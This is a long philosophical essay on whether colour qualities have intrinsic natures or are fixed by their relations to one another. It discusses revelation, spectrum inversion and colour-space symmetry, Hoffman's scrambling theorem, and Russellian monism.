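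Clark replies to Boghossian and Velleman that a shade can have a location in quality space without looking as though it has one. If it takes three dimensions to describe an observer's ability to tell colours apart, then each shade he sees has a value on each dimension, whether or not he sees it as having those values. This reply saves the quality-space account but gives up revelation, since part of what the quality is would not show up in the experience. It is therefore available to Clark but not to someone who relies on the argument from acquaintance.

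Broi describes several ways a believer in revelation might resist. They could deny that resemblances are internal while accepting that they are necessary, though it is hard to see what would then explain the necessity. Or they could say that people are bad at working out what their experiences present. Broi answers that people readily draw other conclusions from experience, such as how many people are in a room, which notes are in a chord, and which of two colours is brighter. It would be surprising if they could find no trace of the brightness scale when they looked at just one colour. The mistake would also be unusual. Philosophers who disagree about whether orange looks like a mixture are interpreting something they can all point to, but here there seems to be nothing to interpret.

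The most interesting reply is that each shade has a simple feature of its own, which a single experience fully reveals, and that any two such features together ground the resemblance between the shades. On this view, the grounding is a brute fact that nothing further explains. Broi objects that this leaves the grounding a mystery. He also argues that if resemblance relations were fundamental, it should be possible to rearrange them, so one shade might only happen to be brighter than another.

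His demand for an explanation may be too strong. His general argument assumes that a resemblance can be explained only by finding it, and everything that grounds it, within the essence of each quality taken alone, and he admits that this is controversial. Perhaps it takes both qualities to explain their resemblance, in which case we shouldn't expect anyone to foresee the similarity of red to orange from red alone. Still, defenders of intrinsic natures who give the brute-fact reply have little to say against Clark's argument that simple natures could not guarantee any resemblances, since they assert the guarantee but don't explain it.

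If Broi is right, the two arguments for the intrinsic view are hard to combine. The argument from resemblance works only if qualities have natures rich enough to explain how they are alike, but according to revelation, those natures include only what a single experience displays. One can keep the argument from resemblance by saying that part of each quality's nature is hidden from experience. But then acquaintance with red no longer guarantees that the hidden part of its nature isn't relational.

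### Is an indescribable nature an empty notion?

Critics often say the purely relational view is empty. The most famous version is Newman's objection that if we describe only a structure, we say little more than how many things there are. Relationalists can make a similar charge against intrinsic natures, because if nobody can say what the intrinsic nature of red is, it is fair to ask what the phrase adds.

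Dennett thinks that the notion of qualia is too confused to repair and that no properties fit it. He says philosophers have traditionally taken qualia to be ineffable, intrinsic, private, and directly apprehensible in consciousness. The first two features are connected, because a simple property with no parts gives us nothing to describe it by. Dennett recalls Ludwig Wittgenstein's image of a thing in a box that plays no part in how people talk, so that the box might as well be empty.

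His best-known case concerns two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep the taste of Maxwell House coffee constant. After some years, neither enjoys the coffee any more. Chase says that it tastes as it always did, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says that his standards have not changed, but that the coffee now tastes different to him and he would still love the old taste.

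Chase's attitude to the taste seems to have changed while the taste stayed the same, whereas for Sanborn the taste itself seems to have changed. Yet each man is comparing today's coffee with a memory that may have changed too. The taste may have drifted too slowly for Chase to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Dennett makes the same point with an imaginary surgeon who could alter either a patient's colour experiences or the patient's memory of earlier ones. The patient would notice a change but could not tell which operation had caused it. Outside evidence might help. If Chase did badly at recognising coffees he had tasted only minutes before, there would be little reason to trust his memory of a taste from years ago. But he would then be relying on tests that anyone could carry out, rather than on direct knowledge of a private quality.

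In *Coffee Tasters*, Alter, Howell and Kind describe the case as casting doubt on whether the traditional conception of qualia is coherent. The case gives good reason to doubt one part of that conception, the claim that people can tell by introspection alone whether a quality has stayed the same over several years. But it does not show that there is no fact about whether the quality has stayed the same. A person can forget how heavy a suitcase felt last summer, even though it did feel some particular way.

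The purely relational view offers another way to distinguish the two men. If coffee tastes as similar to chocolate, burnt toast and tea for Chase as it did when he started, it has the same place among his tastes and therefore, on this view, the same quality. Experimenters could test this by comparing his old similarity ratings, if they had kept them, with new ones. A defender of the intrinsic view would object that all his tastes might have changed together, leaving every similarity as it was. The relationalist would reply that in that case no quality had changed. Dennett's own position doesn't depend on this answer, since he concludes that talk of qualia should stop altogether.

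Rosenthal thinks that describing qualities seems hopeless only because people try to describe them one at a time. He mentions Ned Block's answer to the question of what qualia are, which borrows Louis Armstrong's remark about jazz that anyone who has to ask will never know. Yet we can easily tell someone that a colour is less vivid and slightly yellower than a ripe tomato. Defenders of intrinsic natures may reply that this leaves out what the colour is like in itself, but Rosenthal sees no reason why an objective description must treat each quality separately, when we understand many other things best through their relations.

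He is right that qualities are much easier to describe than Block's remark suggests. But his kind of description works best for people who already know some of the qualities it mentions. A person who has seen red and yellow can get a good idea of orange from being told that it lies between them. Before her release, Mary knows all the comparisons but has seen none of the colours. If she still doesn't know what orange is like, it isn't because the descriptions she was given left out how the colours relate to each other.

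The realist about intrinsic natures can also reply that a person can know something without being able to describe it. Clark's own account of colour words makes this plausible. He doubts that any ordinary word has a meaning detailed enough to pick out exactly the right shades, and he thinks people learn "orange" from a few samples and an inborn sense of what resembles what. They can recognise the colour perfectly well but can say almost nothing about it. Clark considers this a skill of telling colours apart, whereas the realist takes it as a sign that people know the colours themselves.

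Broi distinguishes two forms of the realist's reply. The first holds that people can know truths about the essence of red that they cannot express in a public language. Broi's argument still applies to this form, because his definition of Revelation allows for such truths, and they would have to include whatever grounds red's resemblances. The second form draws on Bertrand Russell's distinction between knowledge of things and knowledge of truths. It holds that a person can know red itself without being in a position to know, of each of its essential features, that red has it. This form avoids Broi's argument, whether or not the knowledge can be put into words. But it also weakens the case for the intrinsic view, because someone who knows red in this way, and knows no truths about its essence, is not in a position to say that the essence isn't relational.

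## Spectrum inversion and symmetry in quality spaces

Defenders of the intrinsic view can argue for it without claiming that anyone knows the essence of red. They can describe two people whose colour qualities differ but are related in the same way. If tomatoes produce red in one person and green in the other, and the relations among their qualities match perfectly, something besides those relations must explain the difference.

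John Locke described a case of this kind in 1689. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* quotes his suggestion that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men would have called violets "blue" since childhood and would tell the flowers apart equally well, so they would never discover the difference. In the modern version, Nonvert has ordinary colour experiences and Invert's are shifted halfway round the hue circle. Invert experiences green where Nonvert experiences red, and yellow where Nonvert experiences blue. Philosophers call this spectrum inversion, although the light and the colours of objects are the same for both people.

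Most of the literature uses the inversion case to argue against functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role (what produces it and what it leads to) determines its type. That argument needs Invert and Nonvert to have the same causal organisation, whereas an argument against the purely relational view needs Invert's qualities to be related to one another in the same way as Nonvert's. Two people's making the same discriminations and similarity judgements is good evidence that their qualities are related in the same way, but doesn't guarantee it.

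One argument for the possibility of inversion starts with a change in a single person. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who says one morning that everything red looks blue and everything blue looks red, and remarks how cold the glowing coals look. Sydney Shoemaker and Ned Block extend the story so that the person learns to call the coals "red" again while still remembering how they used to look. Then she forgets, and her behaviour no longer shows that anything happened. If this could happen to an adult, it seems someone else could have had inverted colour experience from birth. Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument also relies on qualities changing within one subject.

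Critics such as Dennett doubt that her qualities are still swapped after she forgets. She now uses colour words without hesitation and has no sense that anything is wrong, so perhaps her old qualities have come back. The story also assumes that her behaviour could match other people's after the swap. Whether it could depends on the symmetries of colour space.

### Counting the symmetries of a square

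Suppose that red, yellow, green and blue lie in that order at the corners of a square with sides of 4 units and diagonals of √32 (about 5.7) units. An automorphism can move red to any of the four corners. Yellow must then go to one of the two corners next to red's new corner, which leaves only one possible corner each for green and blue. The square therefore has 4 × 2 = 8 automorphisms, which are four rotations (including the one that moves nothing) and four reflections.

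Four colours can be placed on the corners of a square in 24 ways. Rotating or reflecting any of them gives eight placements with the same distances between colours, so the 24 placements form three groups of eight. The groups differ only in which colour lies diagonally opposite red. We can work out from the distances that this colour is green, but not which corner is red's. If Invert's qualities are Nonvert's rotated by half a turn, all their similarity judgements will agree.

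If the side between red and yellow shrinks to 3 units, the square becomes a symmetrical trapezium and both diagonals shrink to about 5.3. Red and yellow are now the only colours 3 units apart, so an automorphism must either leave both in place or swap them. The only two automorphisms left are the identity and the reflection that swaps red with yellow and green with blue. The reflection also swaps the yellow–green side with the blue–red side, so it is an automorphism only if those sides are equal. If the blue–red side lengthens to 5 units, only the identity remains.

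| | Red–yellow | Yellow–green | Green–blue | Blue–red | Red–green | Yellow–blue | Automorphisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Trapezium | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2 |
| Lopsided shape | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6.3 | 1 |

In the lopsided shape, red is the only colour whose distances from the others are 3, 5 and 5. Suppose Invert has the same four qualities as Nonvert, but with red and green swapped, so that she experiences green when she sees tomatoes and red when she sees grass. For Nonvert, tomatoes differ from lemons by 3 units and grass by 4, while for Invert these distances are reversed. An experimenter could discover the inversion by asking each whether tomatoes or grass look more like lemons.

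The square is a problem for the purely relational view even if only one person exists, because red and green are different qualities with the same pattern of distances. The lopsided shape does not have this problem. When Invert and Nonvert look at a tomato, the qualities they experience have different places in the shape, so a relationalist can agree that the qualities differ.

### Is human colour space lopsided?

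The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* credit Bernard Harrison with first raising the problem of asymmetry, in 1967. The philosopher C. L. Hardin and the vision scientist Stephen Palmer later examined it in more detail. One asymmetry is that yellows are most vivid, or saturated, when light, while reds and blues are most vivid when darker. If Invert's hues were rotated by half a turn, she would judge the most vivid colours she calls "blue" to be lighter than the most vivid colours she calls "yellow", while Nonvert would judge the opposite.

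The hues are also unevenly spaced. People can distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. A half-turn would therefore move some different bluish reds onto the same yellowish green, so Invert would be unable to distinguish some stimuli that Nonvert can.

In 1999 Palmer identified three inversions that avoid the problem with saturation. The first reverses the red–green axis. The second reverses the blue–yellow and black–white axes together, so that light yellows change places with dark blues. The third reverses all three axes. Doing any two of these in succession has the same effect as the remaining one, so together with the identity they combine like the four symmetries of a rectangle.

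Uneven spacing is still a problem for these inversions. The Munsell colour system places red, yellow, green, blue and purple at equal intervals around a circle. Blue and red are two intervals apart, with purple between them, while red and yellow, yellow and green, and green and blue are each one interval apart. Reversing red and green moves the two-interval gap to between blue and green, which are normally one interval apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that this inversion would be detectable. The same reasoning seems to apply to Palmer's other two inversions, one of which moves the gap to between yellow and red, and the other to between yellow and green.

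However, the Natural Color System puts red, yellow, green and blue at equal intervals, because it arranges the other hues by how much of each of these four they appear to contain. Whether the spacing is symmetrical depends on what the map measures. If distance means the number of steps a person can discriminate, as it does for Rosenthal, the longer stretch between blue and red through purple makes the spacing asymmetrical.

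Other differences between colours could make an inversion detectable even if the distances were symmetrical. Dark yellow is brown, which looks like a different kind of colour, but dark blue is still blue. Pale bluish red is pink, while pale greenish yellow looks much like vivid greenish yellow. Red seems warm and blue seems cool, and Hardin suggests that this may not come only from learning to associate colours with temperature. But it is hard to know how many of these differences belong to the qualities themselves and how many to the way people name and group colours. Block suggests that our readiness to name light red ("pink") but not light green might be genetic, and that other people could have similar visual experiences without this habit.

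Scientists have not shown that nobody has an inverted spectrum. An inversion counts as "detectable" here if it would make any difference to behaviour, however subtle. In 1974 one vision scientist suggested that the genetics of colour blindness would produce a few people whose red and green are reversed. That now seems unlikely, but it was an ordinary scientific hypothesis.

The asymmetry of human colour space also wouldn't settle the matter for every possible perceiver. Shoemaker imagines someone who sees only black, white and shades of grey, for whom reversing light and dark might preserve every similarity. Block suggests creatures with visual experiences much like ours but without our asymmetries. If relations are to fix every possible quality, relationalists must explain these cases too. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue that every possible quality space must be asymmetrical, and if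 they are right, neither example works. But a relationalist can't defend their claim by assuming that relations distinguish all qualities, since the examples are partly meant to test that assumption.

Relationalists can also appeal to relations outside colour space. Robert Van Gulick, in *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), holds that the nature of colour experience depends on these as well. If black and white had symmetrical places among the greys, but one was more like silence and the other more like noise, those similarities would distinguish them.

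Adding relations to objects is riskier, because of another of Block's cases. On his Inverted Earth the sky is yellow and fire hydrants are green, but the inhabitants' colour words are also swapped, so they call the sky "blue" and the hydrants "red". A traveller arrives wearing lenses that swap the colours back, so everything looks normal to him. Block argues that after many years the traveller's word "red" also means green and his experiences of the hydrants represent them as green, though the quality of those experiences hasn't changed. If so, an experience's relations to objects can change while its quality stays the same. However, the asymmetries of human colour vision would give a real traveller clues to the swap, so Block again allows that the argument may need creatures slightly different from us.

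### Rosenthal on undetectable inversion

Rosenthal has a different objection, which doesn't depend on the shape of human colour space. Rosenthal thinks undetectable inversion seems conceivable only to people who think that consciousness is built into every quality. They believe a person's qualities can be known only through her own awareness, so nobody else could detect a difference. But Rosenthal thinks we often know about other people's qualities. For example, we can tell from someone's behaviour that she is in pain, and the pain we know about is the same type of state that she is aware of. If we can learn about qualities in this way, we could find out about an inversion.

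He adds that a quality's reliable causal connections with stimuli and behaviour are part of its nature, and he sees no non-question-begging reason to deny this. His positive account gives each quality a unique location in a space built from just noticeable differences. On that account, two people with the same map of discriminable stimuli have the same qualities.

People differ over which light looks pure green. Clark uses these differences to argue against intrinsic qualities, but they fit Rosenthal's view well. In a 1968 experiment, fifty people chose wavelengths from 490 to 520 nanometres as pure green. A light 15 nanometres from a person's choice looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. The same light therefore probably produces somewhat different qualities in different people, and ordinary tests revealed the difference.

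But these tests find which stimulus has a given place in each person's space. If two people's spaces match completely, the tests will find no difference. Rosenthal also cites a 2014 experiment by Liam Norman and colleagues in which a masked stimulus affected the perception of the mask when the two matched in surface colour, but not when they matched only in the light they reflected. He takes this to show that a conscious state and an unconscious one had the same quality. Even if he is right, both states belonged to one person, and comparing the qualities of two people is harder.

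So we can accept that qualities have effects, and even that they occur unconsciously, while doubting that their effects always reveal which qualities they are. A quality in one person might have the same effects as a different quality in another. To rule this out, Rosenthal needs his claim that location in the space individuates a quality, which someone who believes in inversion rejects. His argument does show that we shouldn't infer the possibility of inversion just from the supposed privacy of experience.

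### Replacing every quality

Asymmetry rules out some ways of rearranging a single set of qualities, but it doesn't rule out replacing the whole set. Suppose someone has none of our colour qualities. Instead of red, yellow, green and blue, she has A, B, C and D, which no human has ever experienced. The distances between them match those in the lopsided shape in the table, with A in red's place. She makes the same similarity judgements as Nonvert because her qualities really resemble one another in the same pattern.

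Matching red, yellow, green and blue with A, B, C and D is an isomorphism between two sets, so it doesn't require either shape to have a symmetry. Since the lopsided shape has only one automorphism, only one matching preserves the distances. We can therefore infer from the structure that A corresponds to red, but not whether A is red.

Palmer's isomorphism constraint is a related limit on what science can find out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behavioural tests can reveal how a person's qualities are related to one another, but not what they are like apart from those relations. If the alien qualities are possible, such tests could not distinguish the person who has them from Nonvert.

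Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, replies that Palmer assumes too much. He argues that nobody can coherently specify two qualitatively different sets of experiences with the same relations, and concludes that such sets are not logically possible. A is certainly hard to describe. I have said only that it is not red and that it has red's pattern of distances, and a relationalist can object that the second statement contradicts the first.

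But a failure to describe a quality doesn't always show that it is impossible. Knut Nordby, a vision scientist who could see only in black, white and grey, could learn all about the similarities among colours, but he presumably couldn't imagine red. There may likewise be qualities that we can't imagine. Harrison denies that any of them could stand in the same relations as our colours, and Nordby's case doesn't show otherwise. Replacement is therefore not obviously incoherent, but no one has specified a clear example of it.

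Relationalists can also suggest that if A and red are different qualities, they may occupy different places in a larger space that includes both human and alien qualities. Suppose this space contains all eight qualities, and every human quality is 20 units from every alien one. The identity is the only automorphism of each group taken alone, but the combined space has two, because exchanging the whole groups also preserves every distance. Replacement is then a permutation of the larger space. If red were 21 units from B while A remained 20 units from yellow, the exchange would no longer preserve every distance, and relations alone could distinguish A from red.

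No one knows whether such distances between different people's qualities exist. On what Shoemaker calls the Frege–Schlick view, it makes sense to compare one person's qualities at different times, but not to compare them with another person's. If so, there is no fact about whether A is the same as Nonvert's red, and the replacement case can't be set up. A drawback is that, on this view, the quality of a person's experience could not simply be the property of being an experience of something that looks red, because it does make sense to say that tomatoes look red to most people.

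Timothy Schoettle even uses inversion to argue for the relational side. He imagines someone who is physically the same each day, in the same physical surroundings, and who says every morning that the colours have all switched again. According to Schoettle, the person's words express a different belief each day, because the content of their colour beliefs has inverted. He takes this to support Hans Reichenbach and Rudolf Carnap's view that similarity and difference are fundamental to how we represent coloured objects. An advocate of intrinsic qualities could say instead that the person's red and green really do change places each night, and we can't tell from the story alone which description is right.

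### Hoffman's scrambling theorem

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman claims to have proved that inversion is logically possible. In *The scrambling theorem* (2006) he goes further and concludes that any one-to-one rearrangement of colour experiences is possible, whether or not colour space is symmetrical. In its simplest form, the construction goes like this:

1. Let X be the set of Nonvert's colour experiences. Let f(w) be the experience that a stimulus w produces in him, and let g(x) be his response to an experience x. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two experiences, with larger numbers for less similar ones.
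2. Choose any one-to-one rearrangement s of the experiences in X. It doesn't have to preserve their distances.
3. Suppose the same stimulus w gives Invert the experience s(f(w)).
4. Define Invert's responses and distances by first undoing the rearrangement. Her response to x is g′(x) = g(s⁻¹(x)), and the new distance is d′(x, y) = d(s⁻¹(x), s⁻¹(y)).
5. Her response to a stimulus w is then g(s⁻¹(s(f(w)))), which equals g(f(w)), Nonvert's response. In the same way, the new distance between her experiences of any two stimuli equals the old distance between Nonvert's.

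The argument does not require symmetry, because step 4 adjusts the functions to fit whatever rearrangement we choose. M. H. A. Newman carried relations over to other items in the same way when he objected to Bertrand Russell's account of physical knowledge.

But the adjusted distance may no longer measure similarity. If s swaps red and green in the lopsided shape, Invert experiences green when she sees a tomato and yellow when she sees a lemon. The distance between green and yellow is 4, but the new function assigns them 3, the original distance between red and yellow. If d measures how unlike the qualities are, d′ is incorrect for this pair. The two functions agree on every pair only when s is an automorphism, and the only automorphism of this shape is the identity.

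Perhaps there could be someone whose judgements followed d′ anyway. She would say that tomatoes and lemons differ by 3, although the qualities she experiences differ by 4, and she would make similar mistakes about her other colours. She would behave just as Nonvert does, so she might still be a problem for some kinds of functionalism. But she is not a counterexample to the purely relational view, because the actual similarities among her experiences of tomatoes, lemons and grass differ from those among his.

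One can avoid this conflict by letting s match human qualities with the alien ones. We know nothing about how the alien qualities resemble one another, so d′ can't contradict anything we know. But the construction doesn't show that d′ measures their similarity. For d′ to measure it, different qualities would have to be able to resemble one another in the pattern of human colours, which is what the theorem was supposed to help establish.

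The construction also assumes that we can rearrange experiences without changing which experiences they are. A relationalist who thinks that an experience's quality is its place in the structure will object to this. We can swap 3 and 5 in the series of whole numbers and redefine "next" so that the new series has the same pattern, but this doesn't show that being 3 is more than having a place in the original series.

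Hoffman concludes that conscious experiences are not identical with functional relations, though he allows that functional relations might help to cause them. In *Consciousness and the Interface Theory of Perception*, he later combines the theorem with a separate argument from evolution to conclude that the brain doesn't cause consciousness either, and that consciousness is fundamental. The theorem would support only the claim about identity, and even for that claim it assumes that an experience can remain the same experience when its functional relations change.

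### From conceivability to possibility

Without a proof, the case for replacement depends largely on replacement seeming conceivable. In 1972 Block and Jerry Fodor similarly appealed to the conceptual coherence of inversion to defend it against functionalism. But a description can be free of contradiction and still describe something impossible. No one could have discovered just by thinking about gold that its atomic number is 79, yet on the usual view gold could not have had any other atomic number. A relationalist can likewise say that red may be a place in a structure, even though we can't discover this by thinking about how red looks.

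Defenders of the intrinsic view may reply that red is unlike gold because an experience of red is just as it seems. Thomas Nagel similarly doubts that appearance and reality can be separated in experience. If he is right, what we can conceive may be a better guide to what is possible for red than for gold. Rosenthal rejects the assumption, and Broi's argument against revelation gives others a reason to be cautious. If each colour's nature includes something that a single experience doesn't show, we could easily imagine red and an alien quality having the same relations without noticing why this is impossible.

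Rosenthal also distrusts philosophers' intuitions in general. He says once we know a philosopher's theory, we can reliably predict which intuitions she will report, and he concludes that the intuitions express the theory. The argument would also weaken the opposing intuition that two different sets of qualities could not have the same structure.

It is easier to find fault with an argument for inversion than to prove that inversion is impossible. Littlejohn argues in *On the Coherence of Inversion* that one attempt to prove undetectable inversion impossible proves too much. He thinks that even someone attracted to functionalism can reasonably remain agnostic. Agnosticism also seems right about replacement, which neither Hoffman's theorem nor the asymmetry of colour space settles.

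The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if conceivability establishes possibility, the argument against functionalism doesn't need inversion. We could instead imagine a zombie, which is functionally the same as a person but has no conscious experience. Zombies don't provide the same argument against a relational view on which qualities are fixed by their relations to one another. A zombie has no conscious qualities that could stand in such relations, so it can't be a case of different qualities in the same structure, as replacement would be. A zombie would, however, threaten a view on which the ability to discriminate stimuli is enough for conscious experience.

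## Russellian monism and the natures beneath physical structure

Another argument for natures beyond structure starts from physics. Physicists describe an electron's mass by how the electron accelerates when a force acts on it, and its charge by how it attracts protons and repels other electrons. In the 1920s Bertrand Russell argued that such descriptions cover what mass and charge do but leave out what they are. Russellian monists think that something underlies this behaviour and also helps to make up conscious experience.

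The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* presents the view as a combination of three theses:

- Structuralism about physics: physics describes the world only in terms of its structure in space and time and its dynamics, meaning the changes in that structure.
- Realism about quiddities: there are properties, known as quiddities, that underlie this structure and dynamics.
- Quidditism about consciousness: quiddities are relevant to conscious experience. Many Russellian monists say that they constitute it, either alone or together with structure.

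A quiddity is supposed to explain an electron's behaviour much as a ball's roundness explains why it rolls. But roundness is both intrinsic and structural, so calling quiddities "intrinsic" doesn't distinguish them from structural properties. The philosopher Derk Pereboom therefore borrows a distinction from Leibniz and Kant. An intrinsic property is relatively intrinsic if extrinsic properties of the thing or its parts ground it, as the distances among a ball's parts ground its roundness. Otherwise it is absolutely intrinsic, as Pereboom takes quiddities to be.

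Some philosophers agree that physics describes only structure but deny that anything lies beneath it. Russellian monists find this implausible because such a world would seem to contain no substance or qualities, though that mostly restates the disagreement. A dualist could also accept quiddities but deny that they have anything to do with consciousness. The main reason for connecting quiddities with consciousness is economy. Physical structure seems to need a foundation, and consciousness seems to need a place among physical causes. Quiddities would meet both needs if they were the foundation and also constituted experience.

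### The structure-and-dynamics argument

Chalmers gives the best-known argument that experience goes beyond structure:

1. Physical descriptions characterise the world in terms of structure and dynamics.
2. Whatever one can deduce from truths about structure and dynamics is itself a truth of that kind.
3. Truths about consciousness are not truths about structure and dynamics.
4. So nobody can deduce truths about consciousness from physical descriptions.

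Pautz (2015), in *A Dillemma for Russellian Monists About Consciousness*, illustrates the idea with a world made of pixels. Some of the pixels form people with yellow faces, who can't see individual pixels but develop a theory of them. The theory covers how the pixels are arranged and three properties, X, Y and Z, that obey simple laws. The pixel people can't work out from this theory why their faces are yellow, but they could if they learned that one of the three properties was yellowness. Russellian monists think that human beings are in the same position with respect to experience.

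The argument's conclusion is about what people can deduce, while Russellian monism is a view about what exists. Many physicalists grant that nobody can deduce experience from physics and still hold that experience is a physical process. To rule out their position, the argument needs the further premise that truths about experience go beyond structure if nobody can deduce them from structure.

### Stoljar's objections

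Stoljar, in *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, argues that no reading of "structure" makes all of Chalmers's premises plausible.

Suppose structural truths are truths about relations. Nothing prevents physicists from describing properties that aren't relations, so premise 1 looks false. Premise 2 fails because the relations among the points in a region of space determine the region's shape, which isn't a relation. Premise 3 fails because some truths about experience are relational, such as the truth that one pain is more intense than another. Torin Alter has suggested that truths about consciousness are not solely about structure, and the truth about the two pains does concern their intensity as well as a relation. But the truth that the Earth is heavier than the Moon isn't solely about a relation either, so by that standard physics isn't purely structural.

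Pereboom's distinction avoids some of these problems. If structural truths are those that don't concern absolutely intrinsic properties, shapes count as structural. The argument then requires that experiences involve absolutely intrinsic properties, and Stoljar sees no good reason to grant this. Feeling as if one is touching velvet may be an intrinsic property of a person, as the shape of her brain is, but in both cases it is an open question whether relations among her parts ground the property.

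Pereboom has offered two reasons for thinking that they don't ground the feeling. The first, which he no longer endorses, is that introspection reveals that the feeling has no parts and no hidden nature. Stoljar doubts that people can learn so much metaphysics by introspection, and Broi's argument against revelation supports him. The claim would also be awkward for most Russellian monists, who think that quiddities constitute experiences. Pereboom's second reason is that we can conceive of all the truths about extrinsic and relatively intrinsic properties holding without the feeling. Stoljar replies that we can really conceive of this only if the feeling is absolutely intrinsic, which is the point in dispute.

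On Chalmers's own reading, a structural truth is one that we can state using only logical and mathematical terms, terms for laws, and terms for space and time. Instead of mentioning charge, a physicist would say that some property obeys certain laws. Stoljar asks what makes a term spatial. On one account that Chalmers favours, spatial words pick out whatever normally causes our spatial experiences. But then a physical truth stated in spatial words already implies something about experience, so the contrast between structure and consciousness breaks down.

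One could instead define spatial words using only laws and mathematics, but then structural truths contain too little information about anything. Someone who knew every such truth about the Earth before life began would know that certain objects had certain properties linked by laws, but might not know that a volcano had erupted. Newman's objection to purely structural descriptions is similar, and some philosophers take it as a separate reason to believe in intrinsic natures. A third option is to leave spatial words undefined, but Stoljar thinks this makes it unclear which words belong on the list.

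He prefers a view he calls Nagelian monism, after Thomas Nagel. On this view, experience seems inexplicable because current physics is incomplete, and an ideal physics may describe physical properties of a kind nobody has yet thought of. The view doesn't depend on whether those properties are structural, so someone can agree that current physics fails to explain red without concluding that red has a non-structural nature.

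The argument also has less force against the purely relational view than it may seem. "Resembles in colour" is not on Chalmers's list of structural terms, and it isn't obvious how to define it using the terms on that list. A relationalist who thinks that red consists in its resemblances to other colours can therefore accept premise 3. Truths about red would go beyond the structure that physics describes because physicists don't mention resemblance among qualities. Anyone using the argument against this relationalist would have to show that something is still missing after all the resemblances are added to that structure.

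### Removing the claim about physics

In *Russellian Monism and Structuralism About Physics*, Alter and Pereboom (2021) argue that Russellian monists don't need premise 1. Russellian monism is a theory of mind, and they see no reason why it should limit what physicists can describe. If future physicists described quiddities directly, that would hardly show that quiddities don't exist. On some versions of the view, mass and charge are quiddities, so physicists already refer to quiddities when they talk about mass.

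Alter and Pereboom replace premise 1 with the claim that some physical truths concern only structure and dynamics. They also give a version of the argument that doesn't mention physics:

1. There are truths about experience that nobody can deduce from structural truths.
2. If so, there are truths about experience that go beyond structural truths.
3. On every physicalist theory except Russellian ones, no truths about experience go beyond structural truths.
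4. So all those other physicalist theories are false.

Alyssa Ney objects that physicists describe mass and charge by more than their effects. For example, they represent mass by a positive real number, and she thinks we learn something from this about what mass is like in itself. Alter and Pereboom answer that a mathematical description still counts as structural on Chalmers's definition. Even if it doesn't, a Russellian monist can agree that physicists describe some intrinsic natures.

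Stoljar's doubts about experience still apply to the new version, because premise 1 relies on the assumption that the feeling of velvet has some feature we couldn't deduce from any structural description. A Nagelian monist may also reject premise 3, because she is a physicalist who doesn't claim that all physical truths are structural.

### Three accounts of quiddities

Russellian monists disagree about what quiddities are. Panpsychists take them to be experiences. They don't usually mean that electrons see red or feel pain, since an electron's experiences might be radically unlike ours. Amy Kind doubts that properties so different from familiar experiences count as experiences at all. Philip Goff attributes the basic experiences to the whole cosmos instead of to particles.

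Panprotopsychists hold that quiddities are not experiences but can jointly constitute them, perhaps when arranged in the right way. An ordinary physicalist could say the same of the properties of atoms, so Chalmers adds two conditions. The properties must not be structural, and someone who knew all about them, and perhaps about structure too, must be able in principle to work out what the resulting experiences are like.

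Sam Coleman's panqualityism is a form of panprotopsychism with a more definite account of the basic properties. Coleman (2016), in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, suggests thinking of them as qualities just like those people experience, except that nobody is experiencing them. Some philosophers find the idea of an unexperienced quality incoherent, but Rosenthal allows something similar within the mind. He holds that a perceiver can have a state with the quality red without being aware of it. Coleman extends the idea of unexperienced qualities to matter in general.

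Panqualityism applies Russellian monism to sensory qualities most directly, because it takes quiddities to be the same general kind of property as red. On the other two accounts, quiddities may be nothing like the qualities we know.

### Adding awareness to intrinsic qualities

If qualities can exist without anyone being aware of them, Coleman needs to explain how awareness arises. He adopts Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, on which a sensory state becomes conscious when the person has a suitable thought about it. In Coleman's version, the brain state already has its quality, and the thought only makes the person aware of that quality. Other physicalists who hold the theory must either explain how qualities arise from matter that has none, or deny that qualities exist.

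Coleman and Rosenthal can therefore agree about what makes a state conscious but disagree about what makes it a state of red. Rosenthal explains the quality red by its place in a space of discriminable stimuli, whereas Coleman holds that it is intrinsic. A higher-order theorist need not be a relationalist, so evidence for higher-order thoughts is not evidence that relations fix qualities.

The same thoughts also explain why each person has a single field of experience. Coleman proposes that each person has one very large thought at a time, which covers all the qualities she is aware of at that moment. It doesn't cover the qualities other people are aware of, because her thoughts cannot reach their brain states, just as her stomach cannot digest what they drank.

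He also uses these thoughts to explain smoothness. A patch of red looks continuous, although the brain cells involved have gaps between them. If the thought represents the cells but not the gaps, the person will be aware of a continuous patch, just as widely spaced television cameras can produce one unbroken picture.

This explanation gives higher-order thoughts some control over how experience seems. If a thought can make a patchy red seem smooth, perhaps it can also make a state seem red when it isn't. Coleman follows Wilfrid Sellars in replying that if there were no qualities anywhere, we couldn't understand how things could even appear coloured. But qualities could exist somewhere even if a particular person's brain state lacked the quality it seems to her to have. Chalmers objects instead that panqualityism faces its own conceivability argument, because it tries to build awareness out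 of things that have none. Coleman disputes this.

### From particles to seeing red

Quiddities underlie fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge, whereas red is a quality of a state of the whole brain or a large part of it. An electron in the visual cortex has the same charge as an electron in a rock or a silicon chip, and so presumably the same quiddity, yet rocks don't see red. Pautz concludes that Russellian monists must also give structure a role. On a simple version of the view, to see red is to have parts with the right quiddities, arranged as in a certain kind of brain state.

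Mendelow, in *Russellian Monism and Ignorance of Non-structural Properties*, gives a more general reason for thinking that quiddities, if they are intrinsic to particles, don't guarantee any human experience by themselves. Twelve balls can all be round whether they are stacked in a pyramid or scattered millions of kilometres apart, so their roundness doesn't guarantee a pyramid, which also depends on how they are arranged. Similarly, the particles in a person's brain could have the same intrinsic natures if they were scattered through space, and then nobody would be seeing anything.

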